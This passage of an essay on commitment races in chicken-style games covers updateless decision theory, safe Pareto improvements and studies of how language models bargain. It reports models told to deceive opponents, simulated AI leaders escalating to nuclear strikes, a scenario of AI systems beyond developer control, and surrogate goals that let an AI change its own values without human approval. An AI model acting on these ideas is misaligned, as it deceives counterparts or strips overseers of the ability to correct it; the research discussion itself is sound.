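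But if agents like Alice make this exception, the opponents who win are those who committed without knowing about it. Committing early and in ignorance can then be the winning strategy, and the race may return. The author still thought his graduated punishments could keep a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster.

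## Can the agents avoid a crash without simply giving way?

If Alice never gives way, she crashes into a committed Bob, but always giving way would give him a reason to commit. Several researchers have proposed remedies between these extremes. Some change how often Alice gives way, and others change what happens when neither driver does.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky uses a version of the ultimatum game to illustrate his rule of occasionally refusing unfair demands. Two players divide $10 and get nothing if they can't agree. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average. If the other player insists on $9, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9.

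In chicken, suppose Bob moves first and Alice considers a payoff of −0.5 each fair. She swerves if he swerves. If he dares, she dares back with probability *r*, which gives him an expected payoff of −10*r*. If *r* is slightly above 5%, daring is worth less to him than the −0.5 he gets by swerving. If he knows *r* but can't predict whether she will dare, he swerves, and so does she. The randomized threat described earlier needed a probability of 11%, because Alice meant to dare even if Bob swerved, which left him with only −1 for swerving.

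Against a committed opponent, Alice now averages about −1.45 instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving. The table shows her average when the rest of her opponents are predictors who know her odds.

| Share of committed opponents | Always yields | Refuses 5% of dares | Always firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | −1 | −0.55 | −0.5 |
| 20% | −1 | −0.69 | −2 |
| 60% | −1 | −1.07 | −6 |

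Occasional refusal beats yielding when fewer than about 53% of opponents are committed. It also beats the firm policy when more than about 5.5% are, so it is a good choice for someone unsure how common committed opponents are.

However, Alice must decide what is fair before she can use the rule to work out how often to refuse. Suppose Bob is on the main road and thinks he has the right of way, so he considers it fair for Alice alone to swerve. If he follows Yudkowsky's rule too, he answers her dares with a dare slightly more than 10% of the time, which makes daring worth less to her than the −1 she gets by swerving alone. When he moves first, he dares on principle. She dares back in one game out of twenty, so she averages −1.45 and he averages −0.5. She sees him as just another committed opponent, while he thinks she is punishing him for something he is entitled to do.

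Soto raised this possibility when he suggested that Bob might punish Alice's standard of fairness itself. One participant in the discussion of his essay described a program meant to allow for such disagreements. Alice's program first looks for a joint plan that both sides consider best. If it finds none, it limits Bob's expected payoff to what he would have received under her plan, minus a small penalty, so that he always gains by moving closer to her standard. Bob's program does the same to her. If the two programs held Bob to −0.5 and Alice to −1, the drivers would lose 1.5 between them instead of 1, which corresponds to a crash in about one game in 38.

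The agents would then lose only a little by disagreeing. But Soto replied that Bob's prior determines whether he moves towards Alice's standard, and he may expect her to move towards his. Soto also asked why Alice would want to dare once she has learned that Bob will dare, unless she values fairness for its own sake.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a related objection to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had imagined an agent that pursues its own payoff but has a nearly absolute rule against letting anyone exploit it. DiGiovanni replied that the rule works only if would-be exploiters respond to it. They might reason that compromise would reduce their bargaining power, and adopt an equally rigid rule against accepting the agent's terms.

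Kokotajlo answered that an exploiter has to benefit, so nobody can exploit a rock or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. DiGiovanni agreed but considered this almost trivial, since Alice also wants to avoid the crash. A Bob who crashes into her isn't necessarily foolish, because he may be carrying out a commitment that looked good when he made it. Kokotajlo accepted that resisting such opponents may not be worthwhile if they are common enough. With these payoffs, the threshold is 53% of opponents.

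### Agreements that bind only if both sign

Alice and Bob could instead try to reach an agreement before either of them dares. Each could make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act in a way that depends on what the other has promised. For example, Alice might commit to swerving if Bob has made the same commitment, and to daring otherwise.

Adam Kalai and colleagues analysed such commitments in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In one version of their model, players may also play the game without committing. The equilibria in chicken include every division of a total loss of 1, as they do for programs that read each other. The theorem therefore shows that a truce can be stable, but not which truce to choose.

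*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that the players may not even agree that a truce would be an improvement. Suppose someone offers to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each driver an average of −0.5. If Alice thinks Bob would otherwise dare with probability *q*, she expects −10*q* from daring, so she prefers the coin toss only if *q* is above 5%. If both drivers are more than 95% sure that the other will give way, both turn down the coin toss and crash. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help much, because a driver who privately expects to lose can get better terms by claiming to expect a win.

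Private information causes similar trouble. Suppose Bob says that his truck is armoured and that a crash would lower his payoff by only 0.5. If this is true, he would rather crash than swerve, but every driver has a reason to say it. He could prove it by showing Alice the truck's plans, but they would also reveal its weak points. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) describes a way for players to reveal such facts only to an opponent who has made a suitable commitment. Bob would show the plans only if Alice had bound herself not to exploit the weak points. The paper proves a folk theorem for this setting too, giving conditions under which the players can avoid wasteful outcomes despite starting with private information.

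*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can learn by trial and error to make agreements like these, without a programmer writing the terms. In each round, every agent first proposed an action for itself. The agents then saw all the proposals, and each decided whether to commit to them. If they all committed, they had to act as proposed. Otherwise, each chose its action freely.

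Each agent tried to increase its own long-run payoff, taking into account how its proposals affected the other agents' willingness to commit. Zhu and colleagues compared these agents with others that learned independently, could arrange payments to each other, or had a mediator that tried to raise the total payoff. They averaged the results over ten runs.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The committing agents learned to propose and accept cooperation nearly every time, for a combined payoff of −2. When they didn't reach an agreement, they defected. The independent learners and the agents that could arrange payments ended up defecting, for a combined payoff of −4.

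A second game had a sharper conflict. If the players chose different actions, one got 2 and the other −1, and if they chose the same action, both got 0. No agreement about a single round could benefit both. But when the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of half a point per round. Zhu and colleagues also ran a public goods game with up to ten players, in which agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. These agents were trained with a version of the method that penalised proposals if they left any player worse off than acting independently.

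None of these games is chicken. In chicken, if Bob is already winning, he has no reason to agree to a truce, and the penalty on proposals that leave someone worse off would even protect his advantage.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents also learned to reject one-sided proposals and to protect themselves by defecting against an opponent who always defects. In chicken, Alice can reject a proposal that she swerve while Bob dares, but she still has to decide whether to swerve if Bob dares anyway.

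### Making the crash cheaper without changing the bargaining

Agreements to avoid a crash can fail because the players disagree about who would have won without them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, so they don't have to settle that disagreement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with a story about two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default both commissions raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

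The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and send only a leader to make any demand. If both leaders then demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1. But the parliaments also tell the commissions to treat this outcome as though it were worth −3. The commissions therefore face the same payoffs as before, and should make a demand exactly when they would have made one with an army. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

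The argument assumes only that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The parliaments don't need to know how the commissions will decide. For example, if both commissions play the symmetric randomized equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

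Suppose Alice and Bob play chicken through chauffeurs, who can drive steel or plastic cars. A steel car crushes a plastic one, so both chauffeurs would normally choose steel. If two plastic cars collide, each owner loses 2 instead of 10. Each owner binds their chauffeur to use a plastic car, provided the other owner does the same, and to act as though a collision still meant a loss of 10. If the chauffeurs would have randomized, each owner's average loss falls from about 0.526 to 0.504. If both would have refused to swerve, it falls from 10 to 2.

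The instruction to act as though a collision meant a loss of 10 is essential. If the chauffeurs acted on the true loss, they would be playing a milder game of chicken, in which each dares a third of the time at the randomized equilibrium. They would collide in one game out of nine, and each owner would lose an average of 0.67, more than with steel cars.

In the original game, nobody has a plastic car. Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse a game of chicken with the same structure, in which every outcome except the crash gives the players the same total. They look for a new game in which each player's payoffs are the old ones adjusted by a single linear formula, so that neither player has a new reason to dare or swerve. In Alice and Bob's game, no outcome without a crash can improve for one driver unless it gets worse for the other. The formula therefore has to leave 0, −0.5 and −1 unchanged, and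 because it is linear, it also leaves the crash payoff of −10 unchanged. Payments between the drivers don't help.

Payments can help if one driver values winning more than the other does. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, payments reduce that driver's loss in a crash from 9 to 6, but the other driver gains nothing.

They also propose a scheme for the symmetric game that involves an outsider. Alice and Bob sign a contract, then write down their moves and reveal them simultaneously. Under the contract, if at most one has written "dare", they drive as written. If both have, they both swerve, and each pays 9.5 to whoever holds a certain ticket. Each driver then ends up with −10, just as in a crash, so neither has a new reason to dare. But nobody crashes, and the ticket holder collects 19.

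The drivers sell the ticket before they write down their moves and split the proceeds. A buyer who expects them to randomize should value it at 19/361, or about 0.05. Each driver's half of that raises their average payoff from about −0.526 to exactly −0.5. The scheme works only if money can make up for the drivers' losses. The drivers also can't make other commitments before the sale, because they could otherwise raise the price by making a double dare more likely. The price must stay hidden until after the game so that neither driver can use it to guess what the other will do.

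### Would each player agree to it?

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the owners can't assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. An owner who can assign them might prefer not to join any scheme. For example, if Alice is confident that Bob's chauffeur will swerve, she may do better by ordering her own to dare.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) therefore studies players who do have such beliefs and who submit programs that can read each other. Its solution is a renegotiation program, which starts with whatever program the player would have used anyway. If both players submit programs of this kind and would otherwise crash, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both players. If the proposals match, they adopt that outcome; otherwise they crash. Alice can still have her program dare, and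 renegotiate only if Bob's dares too. As long as she is certain that nobody will punish her for being willing to renegotiate, she expects to do at least as well as she would without renegotiation.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, each player is willing to fall back at least as far as her worst payoff in any Pareto optimal outcome. In chicken, that payoff is −1, which Alice would get by swerving alone. The players can therefore replace a crash with −1 each, for example by both swerving and each giving up another half point. The theorem can't guarantee them more, because a player who is confident enough of getting her best outcome may refuse to settle for anything less.

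This safety net can make daring more attractive. Suppose each driver loses only 1 when both dare. If Alice swerves, Bob gets 0 by daring and −0.5 by swerving. If she dares, he gets −1 either way. Daring is therefore never worse for him, and the same is true for Alice. If both dare for this reason, each loses 1 in every game, nearly twice the average loss in the randomized equilibrium of the original game.

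DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, gives three reasons why an agent might stay out of an arrangement that would benefit everyone. The other agent might join and then bargain harder, it might stay out and bargain harder, or the two might insist on different arrangements. Two drivers might disagree in this last way if each wants the other to bear more of the loss that replaces the crash.

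To deal with the first worry, an agent can join only if its partner shows participation independence, meaning that the partner's demands are the same as they would have been if the agent had refused to join. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the demands to be the same as if the partner had known about the refusal before choosing them. Suppose Alice dares in 5% of games whether or not Bob joins, but would have dared in only 2% if she had known in advance that he would stay out. She meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second is necessary.

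DiGiovanni also reports that one procedure in the 2024 work offers the fallback to opponents unconditionally, so they have little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this flaw, but the formal details still need checking. A later post listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk names signalling aggressiveness as another obstacle. If Bob insists on bringing his steel car, he may look like someone who will dare, and this could be worth more to him than the protection he gives up.

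The agenda is mainly about AI systems, and the main practical risk it identifies is that someone might rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. One technique, called a surrogate goal, gives an agent's successor a new goal that it cares about slightly more than the original, so that threats will target the new goal instead. A developer who strictly forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval could block this technique if no human can be reached in time. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent safe Pareto improvements, study when agents would choose to take part in them, and prepare AI assistants to help with the research.

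### A delay before commitments bind

Another approach is to give the players time to withdraw incompatible commitments. Alice could commit to dare unless Bob has also committed to dare. But as DiGiovanni notes in the agenda, an agent may worry that others will make incompatible demands if it is known to back down from them. Filip Sondej's Boomerang protocol tries to solve this by fixing in advance which player has to adapt.

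The players make their commitments through a shared registry, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each commitment arrives. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, say one minute. Before the minute is up, the player submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, then reveals the decision afterwards. Only the player whose commitment becomes binding later can make this decision depend on the other player's.

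Suppose Alice commits to dare one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has heard about her commitment. Without the delay, they would crash. Under Boomerang, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment". If she keeps it, she gets 0 and he gets −1, which is 9 more than he would get by daring regardless. If she withdraws it, he gets the same payoff as he would by daring regardless. He can't safely frighten her by revealing a tougher decision early, because anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment.

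Bob still gives way in this example because he was a second late. A further rule lets the players look for a better outcome. In Sondej's version of chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who dares alone gets 10, and one who swerves loses 20 because he ruins his paintwork in a hedge. During the delay, Bob realises that they could both stop, and he could then publicly call Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would lose only 1. If Bob invites her to, the rule lets Alice make her withdrawal depend on his later promise, so she can accept without trusting him. Such a deal isn't possible with the payoffs in Alice and Bob's own table, because they already lose only 1 between them whenever they avoid a crash.

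Boomerang doesn't abolish the race to commit, since the player who registers first still has an advantage. Sondej aims to confine the race to the beginning, so that speed doesn't matter afterwards. He thinks the hardest part would be making the registry cheaper or more convincing than other ways of committing, because players could make forbidden commitments elsewhere. He also mentions that a player could announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to seal and submit it. Someone who expects many more games might dare after registering second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

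Updateless drivers raise a further problem because they can commit without using the registry. If Alice can predict Bob's sealed decision, it doesn't matter that she can't see it. Suppose Bob's policy is to dare even when he registers second. If Alice foresees this, she does better to withdraw, so Bob gets 0 instead of −1. In the agenda, DiGiovanni counts a resolution to follow UDT as itself a commitment, but Boomerang can't delay commitments that players make in their heads.

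### What the players must share and verify

| Remedy | What the players must share | What they must be able to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional refusal | Similar ideas of what is fair | The other's odds of refusing |
| Conditional commitment | A choice of agreement | That the other is bound by matching terms |
| Safer substitute for the crash | A choice of substitute | That the instructions are binding and haven't led to higher demands |
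| Ticket sold to an outsider | A contract and a way to pay for losses | That both drivers act and pay as agreed, and made no earlier commitments |
| Boomerang | A registry and its clock | When each commitment arrived, and that there are none elsewhere |

Some of these facts are much easier to check than others. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) concentrates on promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a certain move. Bob can see whether Alice has arrived in a steel car after promising to bring a plastic one, but he can't see how often she would have dared if he had refused to take part. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty, because other agents might only have to verify that an agent's goal had changed.

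A promise to swerve also needs much weaker enforcement than a threat to dare. If both drivers have promised to swerve, either one gains only 0.5 by breaking the promise, so a bond slightly larger than 0.5 is enough to deter them. Alice needed a bond of more than 9 to make her threat credible.

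## Does the theory apply to AI agents released by rival developers?

Suppose Alice and Bob are now AI agents from competing companies, negotiating for different clients. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text. Its developer then refined the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Instead of a crash, the agents risk a collapsed deal or a price war.

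AI agents suit the theory better than human drivers do in some ways, because they are programs that other people can copy, test and sometimes read. But UDT describes them only if they choose as it prescribes, and a firm policy helps them only if it binds them and their rivals learn of it in time.

### What would count as updateless choice

A model that swerves when it expects a dare is making an ordinary best response. If it dares back, it may be doing so regardless of the circumstances, or imitating the tough negotiators in its training text. To distinguish UDT from these explanations, an experimenter could tell the model that its opponent has already dared, that the two will never meet again, and that any opponent not committed to daring predicts the model's choice perfectly. The experimenter would then vary the share of committed opponents.

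| How the model chooses | Reply to a dare if 5% are committed | Reply to a dare if 20% are committed |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | dares | swerves |
| Ordinary best response | swerves | swerves |
| Stubborn | dares | dares |

Only the updateless model's reply depends on how common committed opponents were beforehand. The experimenter would also have to disguise the problem, since a model may have memorised essays about UDT. The experiments below test broader habits, so they can show at most whether models' behaviour is compatible with the theory.

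### How language models play

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including two versions of chicken. All the models faced opponents with fixed strategies, and 16 of them also played one another. Affonso used a single index to measure risk-taking across chicken and games about signalling and cheap talk. Twenty models scored below 0.09 on this index, which suggests that they usually chose the safe option, but a cautious player might do that under any decision theory.

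The models differed far more in games of cooperation such as the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Opus 4.6 also retaliated, cooperating in 92.8% of rounds after the other player had cooperated but in only 4.5% after a defection. This is weak evidence about chicken, where Alice loses 9 if she answers a dare with a dare. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better move within any single round, so a player loses nothing in that round by retaliating.

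The last of ten rounds is more revealing, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Opus seems to have kept to a policy that no longer served a strategic purpose, as an updateless agent sometimes would. But models that behaved this way mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning, and Affonso can't rule out that they just weren't inclined to reason backward from the end of the game.

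The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models vary in strategic skill and that extra information in the prompt sways them fairly easily. Researchers have begun to use chicken as a standard test. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes it, as an example of brinkmanship, among five two-player games for comparing models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied something closer to chicken between nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and included eight concessions. No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268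 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts as well as strikes.

Never conceding doesn't show that Payne's players were following UDT, because they had other reasons to hold out. They met over many turns, so they had the ordinary incentive to protect their reputations. Their instructions also cast them as leaders of Cold War-style superpowers and described one of the leaders as unpredictable. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it may only have been playing its assigned role. If both sides refuse to concede and are undeterred by each other's threats, neither gains the advantage that a firm player should have under UDT.

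Models can also play the games in which each side submits a program that reads the other's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and telltale class names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

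That is slightly below the 91% accuracy at which a firm policy becomes worthwhile when no opponent is committed. Newer models may well do better, but the test covers only how a program treats a cooperative opponent. Bob most needs to know how Alice responds to a dare, because only that response shows whether she is firm.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for the prisoner's dilemma and for a coin-collecting game. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies wrote programs with feints but gained little from them. After the first round, all the copies relied less on reading their opponent's code and more on how the opponent had played. In simulated evolution, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the prisoner's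 dilemma either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and persist. None of this requires updateless choice, because an ordinary calculation can produce a program that replies well to another program.

### What models answer about Newcomb-like problems

Questions about decision theory test the models' reasoning more directly. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a post from June 2025, reported that every model tested would take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found in early 2026 that models including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 would also take one box, and that they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem. These answers fit functional decision theory, but they don't show that a model is updateless, since updateful evidential agents also take one box. The 2025 post adds that the reasons a model gives may not be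 its real ones.

The most systematic test is DTBench, a set of questions written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers and another 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic says the first group covers situations in which a model's behaviour is reliably predicted or it deals with copies or near copies of itself. A model that scores well on these 407 questions can work out what each theory recommends, but it would not necessarily follow any of them.

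On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to give answers that fit evidential rather than causal decision theory, though nobody is sure why. Few of the questions distinguish evidential answers from updateless ones. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, examined 17 on which Claude Opus 4.7's answer didn't fully match the evidential one. Only two clearly separate updateful from updateless choice. On 13 of the others, the evidential, updateless and functional answers are the same, so Opus's answers didn't fully match any of the three.

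*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post about retraining a model, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 trials out of 100. Human experts disagree about decision theory, so such uniform answers may reflect the models' training more than independent judgement. The prompt's wording may also affect the answer. In one informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes by default, but took one box when the prompt told it to ignore the views of philosophers.

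The main experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* shows how training can change a model's views without anyone teaching it philosophy. The experimenters had Kimi K2.6 play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. For each prompt, they collected 16 attempts, scored each by how well its move did against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. A cooperator never beats its group's average, so the training favoured defection, even though all the copies would have done better if they had all cooperated.

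After 70 steps of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions of DTBench, 24 answers changed from purely evidential to purely causal, and only two changed the other way. The experimenters chose an artificial set-up to make the effect easy to detect, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on exactly this game. But the result shows that an agent's decision theory can change as a side effect of training for something else.

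### Is an agent bound if its developer can retrain it?

In the theory, an updateless Alice needs no steering-wheel trick, because her way of choosing binds her. But if Alice is an AI agent, her developer can retrain her, patch her or switch her off, and her client can give her new instructions. After Bob has dared, these people face the same choice as an ordinary driver, between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. If they would make her swerve, her own firmness does not make her commitment credible. Bob could even bypass her and negotiate with them, as the seller in Schelling's story could seek out the third party who held the buyer's bet.

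Alice can still deter Bob if there is some uncertainty about whether the developers would step in, because any risk of a crash above 10% is enough. But the developers have no reason to leave the outcome to chance. In a negotiation that lasts for weeks, they have time to notice the dare and will almost certainly want to prevent the crash. They can't react during automated bidding that ends in milliseconds, so Alice carries out the policy she started with. Her commitment is therefore more credible in fast games than in slow ones, although a developer could still change her between games.

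Affonso's results suggest that such changes can be large. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Suppose Bob bases his forecast on the previous version of Alice, and is wrong whenever an update has changed her policy. If no opponents are committed and Bob acts on his forecast, Alice gains from being firm only if fewer than about one in eleven updates change her policy.

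A developer could make its agent's threats credible by giving up control of the agent. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on bargains that people might make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, describes a scenario in which states hand decisions to AI systems that retaliate even when retaliation no longer makes sense. It compares these systems to the "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, except that their responses would be proportionate to the offence. Giving up control would bind the agent as throwing away the steering wheel binds a driver. But the developer could not then correct the agent if it proved faulty, and a developer that keeps an off switch for that purpose has to accept weaker threats.

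### Can a rival check the agent's policy?

If Alice's model is closed, Bob's developer can only send it messages and see how it replies. The developer can stage mock dares, but can't be sure that the same model with the same instructions will be used in the real negotiation. Past behaviour is some help in predicting what a model will do. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had models divide money in the ultimatum game and found that their choices varied between models but were predictable from the stakes and from whether the opponent was a human or an AI.

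But an agent's record in one setting can be a poor guide to how it will act in another. In Payne's crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game it played against a different model. When the scenario had a deadline, it won 75% of its games, sometimes by escalating suddenly at the end. In two of those games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down from its threats, and GPT-5.2 then launched a devastating attack. Gemini's forecast fitted the record, but the deadline had changed how GPT-5.2 played.

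Open weights, the published numbers that determine how a model behaves, allow a much better test. Bob's developer can run a copy of Alice and dare against it as often as it likes, without risking a real crash. If the copy swerves in 29 independent tests in a row, that is good evidence that Bob can safely dare, because the chance of this result would be less than 5% if Alice dared back at least 10% of the time. Publishing her weights therefore helps Alice if she is firm, but lets Bob exploit her if she yields.

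Even open weights don't reveal Alice's whole policy, because her client may have given her secret instructions or retrained a private copy. The survey found that prompts easily sway models, which suggests that such changes matter. If Bob knows only which model Alice runs on, he has to weigh several hypotheses about how she will behave. Duclaux and colleagues' formal theory of partial transparency includes programs that do this. The programs put weights on a list of hypotheses, take a vote, and cooperate if the result meets a threshold. With the payoffs used here, Bob's threshold for swerving would be a combined weight of 10% on the hypotheses that Alice is firm.

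Alternatively, each agent could write a short program to conduct the negotiation and show it to the other. As Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, people can inspect and test such a program, and sometimes prove facts about it, while a model's weights are opaque. AI agents can already help with the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Claude models to write most of their 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Lean's proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the code. Alice could give Bob a proof that her program always answers a dare with a dare. He would still need to know that this program will make the final decision and that she can't override it. A third party they both trust could assure him of this by running both programs.

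### The same model on both sides

Rival companies may build their agents on the same open model or rent the same closed one. With the payoffs used here, two exact copies of an updateless functional agent would both swerve, but exact copies also receive the same inputs, and rival agents may not. Suppose Alice's client tells her to concede nothing, and Bob's client tells him to close the deal at any price. If these instructions largely determine what each agent does, their choices are only weakly related, even though their weights are identical.

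If an experimenter ran the model many times under both sets of instructions, counting how often the moves match would overstate the connection between the agents. If each agent independently swerves 90% of the time, their moves match in 82% of games. Alice needs to know whether Bob becomes more likely to dare when her own reasoning leads her to dare. An experimenter might test this by making small changes to the part of the prompt that both agents receive and checking whether their moves change together.

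An updateless model could use the difference in instructions to decide who gives way, just as exact copies could use their positions on the road. This would avoid a crash, but each client wants an agent that serves that client's interests. A client who learned of the policy and expected to lose could switch to another company's model.

The developer is in a better position to solve this problem than the agents are, because someone who trains one model and supplies it to both sides actually chooses both policies at once. To maximize its clients' average payoff, this developer should train the model to swerve when it meets itself. Ordinary decision theory is enough to reach this conclusion. Kimi's training shows how a developer could miss it. Under the same scoring method, daring in chicken beats the group's average whenever fewer than one attempt in 19 is a dare. Training would therefore push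 an always-swerving model towards the randomized equilibrium, where crashes occasionally happen.

Payne's simulations also matched each model once against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and their game was over by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns. Shared weights therefore didn't guarantee restraint. But the copies led states with different strengths, and one match per model is too few to show whether the copies treated their choices as linked.

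### Does releasing first mean committing first?

An early release gives Alice the lead only if her policy stays fixed and her rivals take it into account. Suppose her developer releases her in January, and Bob's developer studies her before training him in June. If she is firm and her policy can't change, Bob's developer will train him to swerve, and she wins. But if Bob's developer trains him to be firm without studying her, they crash. And if Alice's developer updates her in July after studying Bob, she adapts to him instead.

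Publishing a model's weights comes closer to a permanent commitment than offering the model as a service, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Publication still doesn't bind any particular agent, since whoever runs a copy can retrain it. But the original version will remain available, which may matter if many clients use it unchanged.

An agent released early also has an earlier prior, though it is hard to say what a language model's prior is. It might be the model's beliefs after it has read its training text, after reinforcement learning, or at the start of each negotiation. The best policy can differ depending on which of these is used. Suppose 2% of rival agents were committed when Alice's training ended, and 20% are a year later. Under her beliefs at release, a firm policy is worth −0.2 and yielding is worth −1, but the firm policy averages −2 against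 the agents she now meets.

A well-designed updateless policy could have an agent yield if industry figures show a rise in committed agents. The agent's rivals would then have a reason to exaggerate those figures. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent released early makes these commitments when it knows least about the other agents it will meet.

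The companies' own race to release models is a different game, and it may not be chicken. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reported in December that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legal limits on frontier developers but opposed a general pause. These statements suggest that the companies would rather all slow down than all race, but players have the same preference in chicken, in the prisoner's dilemma and in games where each side will cooperate if it is sure the other will. The race is chicken only if each company would rather slow down alone than keep racing against a rival that won't slow down. If a company would keep racing anyway, a rival gains nothing by vowing never to stop. A wish for rules that bind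 everyone suggests that the companies are reluctant to slow down alone, which counts against chicken, though a company secretly willing to give way would have good reason to hide it.

### Would competition favour firm agents?

Even if no developer tries to build an updateless agent, training or competition might produce one. Soto sees pressures both for and against updatelessness. An updateless agent risks a great deal on its prior being right. Soto compares it to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and goes broke sooner than one who limits each bet. An updateful agent avoids such disasters, but others may exploit it until it has lost most of its resources.

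Whether yielding or firm agents last longer depends on what a crash does to an agent and what it can earn elsewhere. Suppose every agent starts with 10 units and drops out when it has none left, and one opponent in twenty is committed. A yielding agent loses 1 unit in every game, so it drops out after ten games. A firm agent drops out after its first crash, but has a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten games. If instead each agent also earns 1 unit per game from other work, and a crash destroys an agent regardless of its savings, yielding agents last indefinitely, while only about 0.6% of firm agents survive 100 games.

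AI agents complicate this comparison because a crash that ruins a client needn't destroy the model. The developer can run another copy for someone else the next day. Developers and clients decide which models stay in use, and they may judge models by their average results. By that measure, firm agents do better as long as fewer than one opponent in ten is committed.

The training method also matters, because the same games can produce either a firm agent or a yielding one. Suppose a developer trains Alice against nineteen predictors, who always know her current policy, and one committed opponent. If the developer compares whole versions of her by their average score, it keeps the firm version, which averages −0.5, while the yielding one averages −1. If it instead compares different replies to the same dare, it reinforces swerving, which scores −1, while holding firm scores −10.

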